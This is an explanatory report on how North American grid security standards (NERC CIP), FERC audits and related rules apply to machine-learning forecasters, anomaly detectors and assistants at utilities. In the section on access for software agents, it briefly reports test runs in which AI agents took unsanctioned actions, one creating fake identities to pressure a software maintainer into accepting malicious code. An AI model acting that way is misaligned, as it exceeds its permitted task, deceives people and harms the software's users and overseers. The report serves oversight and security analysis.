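# How utility and pipeline regulation applies to machine learning

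## Utilities, pipelines and their regulators

Electricity, gas, oil and water companies run equipment that populations depend on and that can injure people when it fails, so governments regulate them more closely than most businesses. These companies increasingly use machine learning, which is software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. They use it to forecast demand, detect faults and, more recently, help control-room staff find and digest information.

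Legislators and regulators wrote most of the rules for utilities and pipelines before machine learning tools were common. Except under the European Union's AI Act, whether the main rules cover machine learning depends on older concepts, such as whether the misuse of a computer could disturb the grid or whether the company that owns the computer is large enough to count as essential. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a paper from Idaho National Laboratory, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) find no widespread regulation of AI in the electric sector and expect standards to lag behind adoption. Their finding fairly describes rules written for AI, but it leaves open how far general rules already apply, which depends on what a tool does and where it sits in the control system.

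### Inside a control room

A small staff in a control room monitors and operates equipment that may stretch across a city or half a continent. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the parts of such a system. The basic unit is the control loop. A sensor measures a physical quantity, such as the pressure in a pipe, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target (the "set point"), calculates a correction and sends it to an actuator, which might be a valve, a breaker or a motor. The actuator changes the process, and the cycle repeats at intervals ranging from milliseconds to minutes.

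Grids and pipelines are too spread out for one set of control loops, so their operators add a supervisory layer called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). A local computer runs the loops at each substation or pumping station. A server in the control centre polls these computers at fixed intervals, every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's example, and checks for urgent alarms between polls. It logs the readings and displays them on the operator's screen. The operator can change a set point or open a breaker from that screen, and the network carries the command to the site.

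Automatic protection forms a layer below the operator. A protective relay on a power line can open a breaker when it detects a fault, without instructions from the control centre. Refineries, chemical works and nuclear plants often also have a separate safety system, with its own sensors and logic, that brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. Engineers traditionally kept this system physically separate from the ordinary controls so that one failure could not disable both, though some newer designs let the two exchange data.

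The harm a model's error can do depends a good deal on where the model sits among these layers. If a model puts a bad recommendation on the operator's screen, the operator may reject it, and if not, the relays may still catch the result. If a model inside the protection layer makes an error, far less remains to catch it. Some failures can also cause harm despite the layers. NIST describes how a grid operator that loses the microwave links carrying its SCADA traffic could become unable to monitor its equipment, then lose a large generating unit and a substation, leading to a blackout that reaches the refineries and water works that need the power.

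Operational technology (OT) means computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. NIST counts a system as OT even if it only sends sensor data to a human analyst, because the system's purpose is to get somebody to act.

IT departments that run office systems such as email, billing and payroll are mainly concerned with the confidentiality and integrity of data. They tolerate some delay, install security updates promptly and restart a machine that malfunctions. In operational technology (OT), by contrast, a restart may halt production, so operators plan outages days or weeks ahead, and both vendor and operator test an update before it is installed. Older OT devices may lack encryption, error logs or even passwords. Safety comes first in OT, and NIST treats any security measure that impairs it as unacceptable.

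OT has become more like IT, and less isolated, as operators have added standard computers, internet protocols and remote access. Machine learning adds to this trend because many models run in a vendor's data centre and vendors update them often. Both practices come from IT and are hard to reconcile with those of control rooms, where staff test every change and limit every outside connection.

### What machine learning does there now

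Forecasting is among the best-documented uses. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned electric and water utility, announced in September 2026 that it was deploying WeatherNext 2, a Google weather model, to improve its predictions of electricity demand. According to Google Cloud (2026), the model produces hundreds of weather scenarios in under a minute and forecasts up to 15 days ahead. A Google executive told reporters that conventional forecasts, which simulate the physics of the atmosphere, lose accuracy after a day or two. WeatherNext 2 instead infers the weather from learned patterns.

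Small forecasting errors are expensive. In Utility Dive's *Santee Cooper partners with Google in shift toward AI-driven forecasting* (2026), Tami Wilson, the utility's finance chief, estimates that a one-degree temperature error amounts to about 100 megawatts of demand, and that running short of power on a very cold or hot day can cost up to $100,000 an hour. She expects the new forecasts to save millions of dollars a year. According to Larson's *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (2026), NextEra, another US power company, reports that it has already saved $20 million by using AI to optimise dispatch, the choice of which plants run and at what output.

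The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, built its own forecasting systems. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes one that predicts how much charge the state's grid batteries hold and another that predicts the consumption of large customers whose demand is flexible. Each forecasts two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and also a day and a week ahead. The main forecast averages the output of several models, and a neural network supplies an extra forecast for some extreme weather. ERCOT is also developing an anomaly detector for market prices, because its existing rule-based checks are slow and could miss some pricing errors for more than six months.

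Language models came into use more recently. In 2025 the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, began a pilot that uses them to manage requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance, according to *ISO 2025 Year in Review* by its chief executive, Mainzer (2025). The vendor, OATI, held listening sessions with more than 200 staff over several months, then trained its models on past outages, internal dictionaries and operating procedures, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. The tool extracts key facts from requests, checks outage records and drafts reports. OATI says it runs the tool in its private data centres.

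NLR, a US national laboratory, is working on a tool closer to live operations. Its *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) presents eGridGPT, a research project that connects a language model to a simulated copy of the grid and gives recommendations to operators. One intended use is helping operators during alarm floods, when a control room may receive 1,000 alarms in an hour.

Enbridge, a Canadian operator with about 18,000 miles of active liquids pipeline in North America, runs several overlapping computerised leak-detection systems, and its staff treat every notification as a leak until they can prove otherwise. The company uses machine learning for less time-sensitive work. Its *Operational safety and reliability* describes models that rank pipe defects so that engineers evaluate the worst ones first. By 2024 Enbridge also had a tool that gave control-centre staff real-time advice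 on moving oil and gas efficiently.

No model in these accounts opens a breaker or closes a valve on its own. People make the final decision, and Wilson at Santee Cooper stressed that they would remain accountable. It is less certain that they can exercise that accountability. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done, or why. It also reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use of AI.

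Many operators also rely on tools they did not build. Stewart and colleagues distinguish utilities that develop their own models, utilities that buy products containing a model, and utilities that install devices with built-in AI, such as smart meters. Large companies can afford testbeds and research partners. Small ones tend to buy, and often lack the bargaining power to get a vendor to change anything. This is a problem for regulation because most of the rules below place duties on the operator, while the supplier may be the one who knows how the model works.

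### Three example tools

Real deployments vary too much to compare rules against, so it helps to fix three hypothetical ones.

The forecaster is a neural network, a type of model tuned on past data, that predicts electricity demand for the next hour. The utility sends recent demand and weather readings to a vendor's cloud, where the model runs, and staff use the forecast it returns to decide how much generation to have ready. The forecaster resembles the Santee Cooper and ERCOT tools, except that it looks only an hour ahead and runs entirely outside the utility's premises. It doesn't control any equipment, but if a forecast is badly wrong, the operator may discover the error with little time to correct it.

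The anomaly detector monitors live measurements from a grid or pipeline for unusual patterns. One common design is the autoencoder, a network that learns to compress ordinary readings and then rebuild them. When it rebuilds a new reading poorly, the reading is probably unlike anything in the training data, and the detector raises an alarm if the error passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but produces more false alarms. An advisory version shows the alarm to the operator, who decides what to do. A tripping version opens the breaker or shuts the valve itself, so a false alarm causes an outage. Utilities are not known to routinely use learned models for tripping, but NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, which the grid's standards body sent to the US Department of Energy in 2024, raised the possibility of AI that adapts protection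 settings without a person changing them.

The assistant is a commercial language model like those behind chatbots. The reading version searches engineering documents, such as manuals, wiring diagrams and switching procedures, and answers staff questions about them. It has no connection to the control network, and its mistakes do harm only if somebody acts on them. The commanding version can also send instructions to equipment through the SCADA system. The California pilot and eGridGPT are closer to the reading version. Santee Cooper intends to let AI agents carry out multi-step processes by themselves, which suggests somewhat more autonomy, but it has not specified which processes.

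### Who regulates what

In the United States, separate federal agencies oversee the electric grid, pipeline security and pipeline safety. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves the grid's reliability standards and can enforce them itself. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a not-for-profit body that FERC certified for this purpose in 2006, writes the standards and does most of the enforcement. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) handles pipeline security, and the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) handles pipeline safety, including leaks, ruptures and control-room practices. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises operators in every sector. In the EU, common legislation sets operators' duties, and national authorities do most of the enforcement.

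| Authority | Instrument | Who or what it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERC and NERC | Reliability standards, including the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) security standards | Owners, operators and users of the high-voltage grid | Binding |
| NERC | Guidelines and white papers | The same companies | Voluntary |
| TSA | Pipeline security directives | Pipeline operators that TSA has notified as critical | Binding |
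| TSA | Pipeline security guidelines | Pipeline operators generally | Voluntary |
| PHMSA | Federal pipeline safety regulations | Operators of gas and hazardous-liquid pipelines | Binding |
| CISA | Guidance on AI and OT security | Infrastructure operators in every sector | Voluntary |
| EU national authorities | NIS2, the 2022 cybersecurity directive | "Essential" and "important" entities, including energy and water companies | Binding, through national law |
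| EU national authorities | Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive | Operators that a member state designates as critical | Binding, through national law |
| European Commission and national authorities | AI Act | Companies that supply or use AI systems | Binding, directly |

An instrument is binding if an authority can penalise a company for ignoring it. The two EU directives bind companies indirectly, through the laws they require each member state to pass, so details differ from country to country. The AI Act is a regulation, so it takes effect without a national law.

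Binding rules apply only to the companies and systems within their scope. NERC counted more than 1,800 registered entities and over 100 standards in 2024, but the federal statute behind those standards excludes local distribution, the lower-voltage lines that bring power to homes. According to Stewart and colleagues, many smaller utilities have moved to the cloud quickly, and have probably adopted AI quickly too, because they face less regulation than large ones.

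Voluntary guidance has influence because operators can write it into contracts and regulators can borrow from it later. But it isn't binding by itself, and the help that comes with it can disappear. In September 2026, CISA dropped six free cybersecurity assessments for infrastructure operators. The head of an industry coalition blamed budget cuts, according to Utility Dive's *Sept. 3* (2026) newsletter.

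For each of the three tools, an operator needs to know what brings it under a rule and what that rule then requires. The tests for coverage differ. Coverage under NERC's security standards depends on physical consequences, particularly whether the loss or misuse of a computer would affect the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes. Under NIS2, it depends on the company's sector and size. Under the AI Act, much depends on whether a part has a safety function. The forecaster could therefore fall under one rule but not another while doing the same work.

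Rules that cover a machine learning system may accomplish less than they seem to. Many of them concern security, such as who may log in, who approves a software change, and how soon the operator must report an attack. A utility could meet all these duties for its forecasting system and still get poor forecasts.

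## When the North American grid standards cover a machine-learning tool

Whether NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover a machine learning tool depends on whether the tool is part of a "BES Cyber System." The company has to decide this and, if the tool is part of one, give the system an impact rating. A higher rating brings more duties.

The Bulk Electric System (BES) is roughly the plants and lines connected at 100 kilovolts or above, but size limits exclude many small plants. According to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, an article from a security consultancy, a single generating unit counts if it is above 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA, a measure of capacity close to megawatts), and a whole plant counts if it is above 75 MVA. A separate provision, also set at 75 MVA, applies to most solar, wind and battery plants. A tool that can affect only plants below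 these limits is generally outside the CIP standards, however quickly it acts.

### What counts as a BES Cyber Asset

The smallest unit in the standards is the BES Cyber Asset. NERC (2023) printed the current definition next to a draft revision, and nearly every clause of the current definition matters for machine learning.

A BES Cyber Asset must first be a Cyber Asset, which is a programmable electronic device, including its hardware, software and data. The standards classify the server rather than the model on it, so the same neural network could be covered on one machine and exempt on another.

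The company then imagines the device "rendered unavailable, degraded, or misused". For a machine learning tool, that could mean a crashed server, a model that has become inaccurate, or a model under an intruder's control. Misuse is often the most demanding case, because even a tool with an excellent record may have connections that an attacker could exploit.

The failure must harm some piece of equipment "within 15 minutes of its required operation, misoperation, or non-operation". The 15 minutes are counted from when the device acts wrongly or fails to act when needed, not from when an intruder first gets in. Malware that sits on a server for a year and then opens a breaker in one second therefore meets the test. The 15-minute limit goes back at least to a FERC rule in the Federal Register (2013). That version also exempted devices connected for 30 days or less for purposes such as maintenance,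 but NERC has since moved those devices into their own category.

A tool is covered only if losing the harmed equipment when it is needed would also affect the grid's reliable operation. The definition sets no deadline for this effect on the grid, so a tool that can shut down a large generator immediately is covered even if other plants could keep supplying customers for hours.

Finally, the company may not take redundancy into account, so it cannot argue that losing one transformer is harmless because a second could carry the load. NERC's guidance on CIP-002, the standard for classifying systems, applies the same rule to backup computers, since a spare machine does not remove a security weakness. The company therefore cannot dismiss the loss of a new machine learning tool because an older one still runs beside it.

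In Order No. 919, issued in March 2026, FERC (2026) approved 11 revised CIP standards, revised 18 definitions, including that of the BES Cyber Asset, and added four new terms. These changes were meant to accommodate virtualisation, in which software imitates several separate computers on shared hardware. NERC's 2023 draft extended the definition to a "Virtual Cyber Asset" and kept the 15-minute test. A machine-learning model may run on a virtual machine with no physical device to itself, and the change will make it harder for a company to argue that such a model falls outside the definition. The revised standards take effect on July 1, 2028, though companies may adopt them sooner, according to the *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* from ReliabilityFirst (2026), one of the six regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards.

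### How CIP-002 rates a system

A company groups its BES Cyber Assets into BES Cyber Systems, each performing one or more tasks that keep the grid reliable. It has some freedom in how it groups them. Each system gets a high, medium or low impact rating under CIP-002. ReliabilityFirst's *CIP low impact from the ground up* describes the ratings as a measure of an asset's importance to the grid. The ratings depend mainly on the plant, substation or control centre that the system serves, so a simple script and a sophisticated neural network in the same position would get the same rating.

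| Rating | Main examples |
|---|---|
| High | Control centres of reliability coordinators, which oversee wide regions; control centres that balance supply and demand for at least 3,000 MW of generation in one interconnection; control centres that run certain major plants or lines |
| Medium | Control centres that run at least 1,500 MW of generation in one interconnection; plants of at least 1,500 MW at one location; transmission equipment at 500 kilovolts or above; automatic systems that can disconnect at least 300 MW of demand |
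| Low | Other BES Cyber Systems at the control centres, substations and plants within the standard's scope |

An interconnection is one of the large synchronised grids that make up the North American network, such as the Texas grid. The 1,500 MW threshold surprises generation operators, according to POWER Magazine's *Understanding NERC Impact Ratings and Compliance Timing for Generation Control Facilities* (2026). A company can cross it by connecting one more wind farm to an existing control room.

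A machine learning tool can also raise a system's rating by itself. At a plant of 1,500 MW or more, only a shared system that could affect at least 1,500 MW within 15 minutes is rated medium. Suppose a 2,000 MW plant has four generating units with entirely separate controls. No single control system reaches the threshold, so each may be rated low. If the owner installs one optimisation model that commands all four units, the server running it reaches the threshold for a medium rating.

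FERC (2026) has also approved a later version of the standard, NERC's *CIP-002-8*, and a revised definition of "control center". For now, auditors apply the older CIP-002-5.1a.

Even if a computer fails the 15-minute test, its owner can still have duties because of what the computer does, which network it is on or what information it holds. Around medium- and high-impact systems, NERC regulates electronic access control or monitoring systems, such as firewalls, login servers and intrusion-detection software. It also regulates Protected Cyber Assets, which are other computers inside the same protected network, and BES Cyber System Information, which is information, such as a detailed network diagram, that could help someone attack a covered system.

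Companies sometimes put a device in the wrong category. FERC's *2024 Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2024) reported that some firewalls classed as access-control systems could affect the grid within 15 minutes. A firewall that carries control traffic could cut an operator off from a substation. A company could easily make the same mistake with an anomaly detector, because it may still think of the detector as a monitoring tool after connecting it to a breaker.

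### The forecaster, the detector and the assistant

The table applies these definitions to the three example tools, assuming that each serves a control centre or substation rated medium or high. Auditors could reasonably disagree about the less certain answers.

| Tool | Does it meet the 15-minute test? | Other coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster read by staff | Probably not | Usually none |
| Forecaster feeding automatic dispatch | Probably | Not needed |
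| Advisory anomaly detector | Depends on how staff must respond | Protected Cyber Asset if inside the control network |
| Tripping anomaly detector | Yes | Not needed |
| Reading assistant | Probably not | Some documents may be protected information |
| Commanding assistant | Yes | Not needed |

If the forecaster fails at two o'clock, staff still have live demand readings and can adjust generation over the following hour. Any harm would come slowly, through the decisions of people who can see that something is wrong. The forecaster therefore falls outside the definition, because the test excludes harm that arrives too late, however large. A bad forecast on a freezing evening might still leave a region short of power, which is worse than many of the failures the definition covers.

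The answer changes if the utility removes the staff from this chain. Suppose dispatch software reads the forecast every five minutes and automatically sends new output targets to generators. A false forecast could then push plants' output in the wrong direction within one cycle. If the software tightly limits how far each plant can move, the harm could stay below what the definition requires. Without such a limit, the test is probably met. The vendor's cloud server could now be a BES Cyber Asset, even though the model it runs is the same. The CIP requirements are hard to apply to equipment that the utility neither owns nor controls.

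The advisory anomaly detector is the hardest case. If it misses a fault, the ordinary alarms and protective relays may still catch it, so a company could argue that the detector's failure changes nothing, but that argument comes close to relying on redundancy. For false alarms, coverage could depend on the wording of the operating procedure. If the written procedure requires staff to open a breaker as soon as the detector raises an alarm, an attacker who controls the detector can probably get the breaker opened within 15 minutes. If staff must first confirm the alarm against other instruments, the case for coverage is weaker. However, the definition contains no exemption for tools that act through a person, and NERC's guidance lists situational awareness, including alarms, among the services a BES Cyber System may support.

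A tripping detector removes most of this doubt because it opens the breaker itself, so its misuse harms equipment in seconds. The remaining question is its rating, which would normally be medium on a 500-kilovolt line and would be low at a small wind farm.

The reading assistant isn't connected to equipment, so the documents loaded into it are more likely to create duties under the standards than the answers it gives. A pump manual from the manufacturer's website isn't protected, but a diagram of the control network probably is, and loading that diagram into the assistant gives the vendor's system access to it. FERC examined this kind of access by AI tools in its 2026 audits. The commanding assistant is a simpler case because anyone who takes it over can send instructions through the SCADA system.

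A small change to permissions can bring an exempt forecaster, detector or assistant under the standards. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* therefore recommends that companies reconsider a tool's CIP-002 classification when an update expands what it can monitor or control. CIP-002 requires a review only every 15 calendar months, and a vendor could turn an advisory product into an active one between reviews, possibly without anyone at the utility filing a change request.

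### What a low rating requires

Most tools that meet the test will probably get a low rating or fall just outside the Bulk Electric System, because most grid equipment does. In its January *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap*, NERC (2026) found that most of the operational technology used for generation, transmission and balancing now falls outside medium- and high-impact coverage. The covered share is smaller than a decade ago and still shrinking. Many newer plants are small solar, wind and battery sites, and NERC believes that nearly all new generation may allow remote access, some of it through companies not registered with NERC.

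Low-impact systems have been subject to a few requirements, including physical security, limits on electronic access and a plan for responding to incidents. The current version of the relevant standard, CIP-003-9, took effect on April 1, 2026, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter March 2026* (2026).

One of those later versions, CIP-003-11, adds duties to authenticate remote users, protect their login details in transit, and detect malicious communications to or between sites with outside network connections. FERC approved it in *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026). FERC counted 1,673 US entities subject to the CIP standards in June 2025 and expects that all of them will have to conform to the new version. It estimated that this would cost the 406 small entities among them about $34,000 each.

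The change is meant to address the risk that an attacker could compromise many low-impact systems at once. Two members of the public objected that the standard does too little about this risk. Tammer Haddad called it a "detection-only approach" and asked FERC to require companies to respond to what they detect. Michael Ravnitzky wanted response deadlines and mandatory separation between parts of a network. FERC declined, noting that companies must already have incident response plans and that NERC was working on guidance. The objectors have a point, since detecting an intrusion does not stop it. FERC's answer is reasonable but incomplete, because it relies on guidance for which NERC has set no firm timetable.

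For machine learning, the more serious omissions are in record-keeping. NERC acknowledges that even CIP-003-11 will leave many basic controls optional for low-impact systems, including configuration management, vulnerability management and disciplined patching. CIP-002 requires a company to identify the sites that contain low-impact systems, but not to list the systems themselves. A wind farm owner could therefore comply without any record that its controller contains a learned model or which version is running. Anyone investigating a strange shutdown would first have to find out both.

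NERC had told FERC that the roadmap would test the standards against emerging risks, including cloud services and artificial intelligence. NERC included AI in the list of 34 risks it asked the industry to rank. In the accompanying scenario, corrupted training data causes an automatic voltage system to adjust transformers back and forth until some customers lose power. But none of the roadmap's recommendations mentions AI. The closest is a proposal to give higher priority to an existing project on third-party cloud services. NERC also recommends mandatory multi-factor authentication for remote access to low-impact systems, which would help protect an AI controller from a stolen password but not from corrupted data.

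### Many small plants under one controller

CIP-002 is supposed to prevent a company from treating a large control centre as a collection of small ones. FERC staff reported in October that their 2026 audits had found this can fail when several companies share one control point. In two arrangements that Ampyx Cyber describes, a parent company or a contractor monitored and controlled plants for several generator operators from a single control centre. Together, the plants met the medium-impact criteria, but each operator had rated its own systems low-impact, and none had accounted for the total in its classification process.

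FERC did not attribute this finding to AI. It is a counting problem, and a related one came up a year earlier, when FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) advised companies to consider distributed energy resources, such as rooftop solar and small batteries, when they rate a control centre. In its 2027 compliance plan, NERC also lists the aggregation of control among the security risks it wants enforcement staff to examine, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan*.

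The finding still bears on AI services. A vendor's model might directly set the output of 20 battery plants in one interconnection, each of 100 MW and each with a different owner. Each plant would ordinarily have a low rating, but the vendor would control 2,000 MW, which is above the medium threshold, and a single bad update could affect all of it. If FERC's staff applied the reasoning of the 2026 audits, they would probably want the owners to account for the whole 2,000 MW.

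It is less clear how the owners would do so. The CIP standards bind companies registered with NERC, and an AI vendor may not be one of them. Each plant's operator would have to learn how much other capacity the vendor controls, which the vendor may regard as confidential. The current definition of a control centre also poses a difficulty, because it covers a facility that hosts operating personnel, together with its associated data centres. The vendor's servers would seem to fit if its staff supervise the plants, but if the model runs unattended, a lawyer could argue that there is no control centre to rate.

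The result would differ again if the model only made recommendations and staff at each of the 20 companies decided whether to follow them. Formally, no single point would then control 2,000 MW. But if all 20 control rooms accepted nearly every recommendation, a faulty update could have much the same effect.

The whole arrangement could fall outside the standards if the plants were smaller. Forty 50 MW batteries also total 2,000 MW, but each would fall below the usual 75 MVA threshold for the Bulk Electric System. NERC's survey included a broadly similar scenario, in which an attacker enters a cloud environment and floods a widely used control interface, knocking 1,500 MW of solar power offline. NERC's roadmap places the companies that pool such resources outside the CIP security baseline and recommends continuing to monitor them, but it recommends no new requirements for now.

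## What the grid standards require: access, change control and cloud hosting

When a machine learning tool is part of a medium- or high-impact BES Cyber System, the company that runs it must control access to it, record software changes, assess the supplier and, over the next few years, start monitoring the network around it. NERC did not write these duties with AI in mind, and although they strongly affect where a tool can run, they have very little effect on how well its model works.

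### Access for people and for software agents

CIP-004-7, the personnel standard, is written as if every user of a covered system were a person. The company must train each user and check their identity and criminal history before granting access. Under Requirement R4, it must authorise access according to need, confirm every quarter that everyone with access has an authorisation on file, and review each account's privileges at least every 15 months. Under R5, it must cut off remote access within 24 hours when somebody leaves, and by the end of the next day when it decides that somebody who has changed roles no longer needs access. R6 sets similar rules for protected information, such as detailed network diagrams.

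These rules work well enough for the staff who run an AI tool. For example, anyone who can raise the anomaly detector's alarm threshold could keep it from flagging faults, so a utility has good reason to give few people that privilege and to withdraw it promptly.

The rules fit software agents poorly. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by operating other software, as the commanding assistant does. If it works through an employee's login, it has all of that employee's permissions, and the logs attribute its actions to the employee. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* urges companies to find out where this could happen and whether their logs of prompts and actions would let them reconstruct an incident. A separate account for the agent is better, because R4's review of privileges covers accounts as well as people. But an agent can't undergo a criminal history check, and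 the deadlines in R5 start only when a person leaves or changes jobs. If a utility ends a pilot and forgets to delete the agent's account, the account could stay open until the next review of privileges, up to 15 months later.

Authorising an agent also guarantees less about its conduct than authorising an employee does. Ampyx Cyber reports that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs in cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute. One agent created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The tests were hacking tasks, so the rate doesn't predict how often a utility's assistant would take such actions, but it is still a reason to limit what an agent's account can do rather than trust the agent to keep to its task.

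For the reading assistant, the harder question is who has access to the documents. CIP-004-7 counts a person as having access only if they can both obtain the information and use it, so a vendor that stores encrypted files without the key has no access. But a language model normally has to process text in readable form, so the vendor's staff may be able to read it, and the utility then has to decide whether to authorise them. Similarly, if a utility loads all its network diagrams into one assistant that every employee shares, an employee who isn't authorised to see a diagram could learn its contents by asking a question.

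### What auditors found in 2026

FERC published its staff's latest audit findings on October 13, 2026. The audits covered several unnamed US companies during the fiscal year that ended in September, and staff from NERC and its regional bodies took part. Most of what the companies had in place met the mandatory requirements, according to Ampyx Cyber, but staff also found potential violations and security risks.

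One of the report's three lessons is about AI. Staff found AI tools increasingly embedded in "CIP-networked environments", roughly the networks that contain covered systems. FERC's examples are ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Ampyx Cyber. The audited companies generally controlled the tools but differed in how they handled the tools' access to systems and information. Staff tied the finding to R4, R5 and R6 of CIP-004-7. They also listed considerations under the standards for network perimeters (CIP-005), system security (CIP-007), information protection (CIP-011) and suppliers (CIP-013).

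The report creates no new requirements, and the practices it recommends beyond the standards are voluntary. But R4 to R6 are already binding, so a company that ignores the lesson may be found in violation at its next audit.

The finding is mildly reassuring, but it comes from a handful of companies, so it can't show how common these tools are across the industry or how well the average utility controls them. Access is also among the easier things to audit, because an auditor can compare a list of accounts with a list of authorisations.

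### A model update that leaves the baseline unchanged

CIP-010-4 requires a company to keep a record, called a baseline, of the software on each covered system. Before making a change that departs from the baseline, the company must authorise it and work out which security controls it could affect. Afterwards it must check those controls, and it must update the baseline within 30 days. For high-impact systems, it must also test the change first and look for unrecorded changes every 35 days.

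The baseline has five elements, and a vendor can change a model's behaviour without changing any of them. Suppose an anomaly detector runs on a server in a 500-kilovolt substation and opens a breaker when its error score exceeds 0.10. Routine switching of nearby equipment produces a score of 0.06. The vendor retrains the model on data from other customers and sends a new file of weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network responds to its input.

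| Baseline element | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system or firmware, with version | Version 9.4 | Version 9.4 |
| Commercial or open-source applications, with version | Detector application 4.2 | Detector application 4.2 |
| Custom software | None | None |
| Network ports open to other machines | Two | The same two |
| Security patches applied | All up to September | All up to September |

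With the new weights, the same routine switching scores 0.14, so the next time a crew switches the equipment, the detector opens the breaker and disconnects the line. On this reading of CIP-010-4, nobody at the utility had to approve the update. The 35-day check would also have missed it, because that check looks for changes to the same five elements.

The utility's auditor could object that the weights are part of the application. If the vendor had called the new release version 4.3, the baseline would have changed and all the duties would have applied. The utility's duty to review the update may therefore depend on how the vendor numbers its releases. NERC's definition of a Cyber Asset includes the software and data in a device, but data is not one of the five baseline elements.

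A utility could complete and document a full review under CIP-010-4 and still install the faulty weights, so the review might not have prevented the false trip. The standard requires the utility to check whether a change weakens security controls, such as login rules and malware protection, but not whether a detector can still tell a fault from routine switching.

The problem is greater when the model runs in the vendor's cloud, because an update then changes nothing on the utility's machines. Ampyx Cyber recommends that the utility reopen a tool's approval when the model version changes, and that it record the model's identifier, the release notes, its own validation results and its decision whether to roll back. The advice is sensible, but no standard requires it, and a utility cannot roll back to a model that the vendor has withdrawn.

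### Whether Order No. 919 closes the gap

The revised standards in Order No. 919 include CIP-010-5, which will replace CIP-010-4 in July 2028. NERC told FERC that the revisions would broaden change management "beyond a baseline-only configuration", because virtualised systems no longer stay on particular servers. A utility or an auditor could use that broader approach to treat a new model as a change. But NERC's reason concerns where software runs, so new weights may not count as a change if the application's version number stays the same. The order therefore leaves the gap at least partly open. NERC could settle the matter in guidance before 2028.

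The order also changes how companies claim exceptions. Until now, a company that could not technically meet certain requirements has had to apply for approval of an alternative. Under the revised standards, which use the phrase "per system capability", a company that can show its system is incapable of a required action may choose an equally effective alternative itself. The phrase replaces the older exception in nine requirements and adds an exception to six others. NERC gives the example of a "black box" device with few settings, which could also describe a protective relay sold with a sealed model inside.

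NERC did not expect companies to claim many more exceptions than before, but the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, thought some emerging technologies would need new ones. FERC accepted the new phrase but refused to rely on audits alone to police it. It directed NERC to set criteria for using the exception, to require companies to report each use and the alternative they chose, and to send FERC an annual summary. Those summaries could eventually show roughly how often utilities run equipment they cannot fully configure.

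### What a utility must ask of its suppliers

A utility could try to close the gap with a contract that requires the vendor to announce every model update, but CIP-013, the standard on supply chain risk, does not oblige it to. The standard requires a written plan for assessing suppliers of medium- and high-impact systems. The plan must address the vendor's notice of security incidents, joint responses to them, disclosure of known vulnerabilities, proof that software is authentic, and control of the vendor's remote access. It does not have to address notice of changes in a model's behavior. The actual contract terms and the vendor's compliance with them are also outside the scope of CIP-013.

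The utility nonetheless remains responsible for any compliance task it hands to a supplier. FERC has taken this position since 2008, when it told companies to write the standards' requirements into their contracts and conduct "vigorous oversight" of vendors. Its 2025 audits found several oversight failures. One company hired a contractor to keep its firewall rules up to date, but the contractor did not do the work and unnecessary connections stayed open. Another relied on a vendor to test its door-access system every 24 months, and the vendor missed the deadline. Neither company promptly noticed that these simple tasks had not been done, and a utility would find it much harder to notice that a vendor had retrained a model badly.

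A NERC team is drafting new supply chain requirements, and in May it was still asking the industry whether the draft was clear enough to audit (NERC, 2026).

### Covered systems in the cloud

No CIP requirement forbids cloud computing. NERC developed the first standards before cloud services existed, and the current ones don't mention the cloud. But FERC staff concluded in 2025 that companies using the cloud for covered functions are "currently" unlikely to be able to produce the evidence of compliance that the standards require.

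CIP-004-7 requires background checks on everyone with access, but a utility may have no way to confirm them for a cloud provider's employees. CIP-010-4 requires a baseline for each system, but providers often hide the details of their hardware and system software for commercial reasons. A utility must also verify the source and integrity of new software, which FERC staff consider extremely difficult in most clouds. They add that a provider would probably refuse to let a customer probe its systems for vulnerabilities. This is less of an obstacle than the others because the requirement FERC cites allows a company to do the periodic assessment on paper instead.

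The number of requirements and devices involved makes the evidence even harder to gather. In Energy Central's *What cloud risks does CIP need to address*, the consultant Tom Alrich counts more than 100 requirements and parts of requirements that would apply to each covered system in the cloud. A provider would have to document compliance for every device that hosted the system during a three-year audit period. Alrich argues that providers would rightly refuse, because their business depends on selling the same service to huge numbers of customers at the same price.

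FERC's finding rests partly on two audits. One company used a cloud service to run its door-access system, and the other used one for multi-factor authentication of remote access to devices inside its control network. Neither could show that it complied with CIP-004-7 and CIP-010-4, and neither had a documented agreement with its provider on roles and security controls. The missing agreements reflect poor management as well as a mismatch between old rules and new technology. FERC staff also found vendors advertising services as "CIP compliant" when the services met one standard and failed several others, and an AI vendor could easily make the same claim.

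The forecasting model can stay in the cloud if staff read its output and decide what to do, because it is then probably not a covered system. If it feeds automatic dispatch at a medium-impact control centre, it probably is covered, and the utility cannot show compliance while the model runs in the cloud. The utility would have to move the model to its own premises or have staff make the dispatch decisions.

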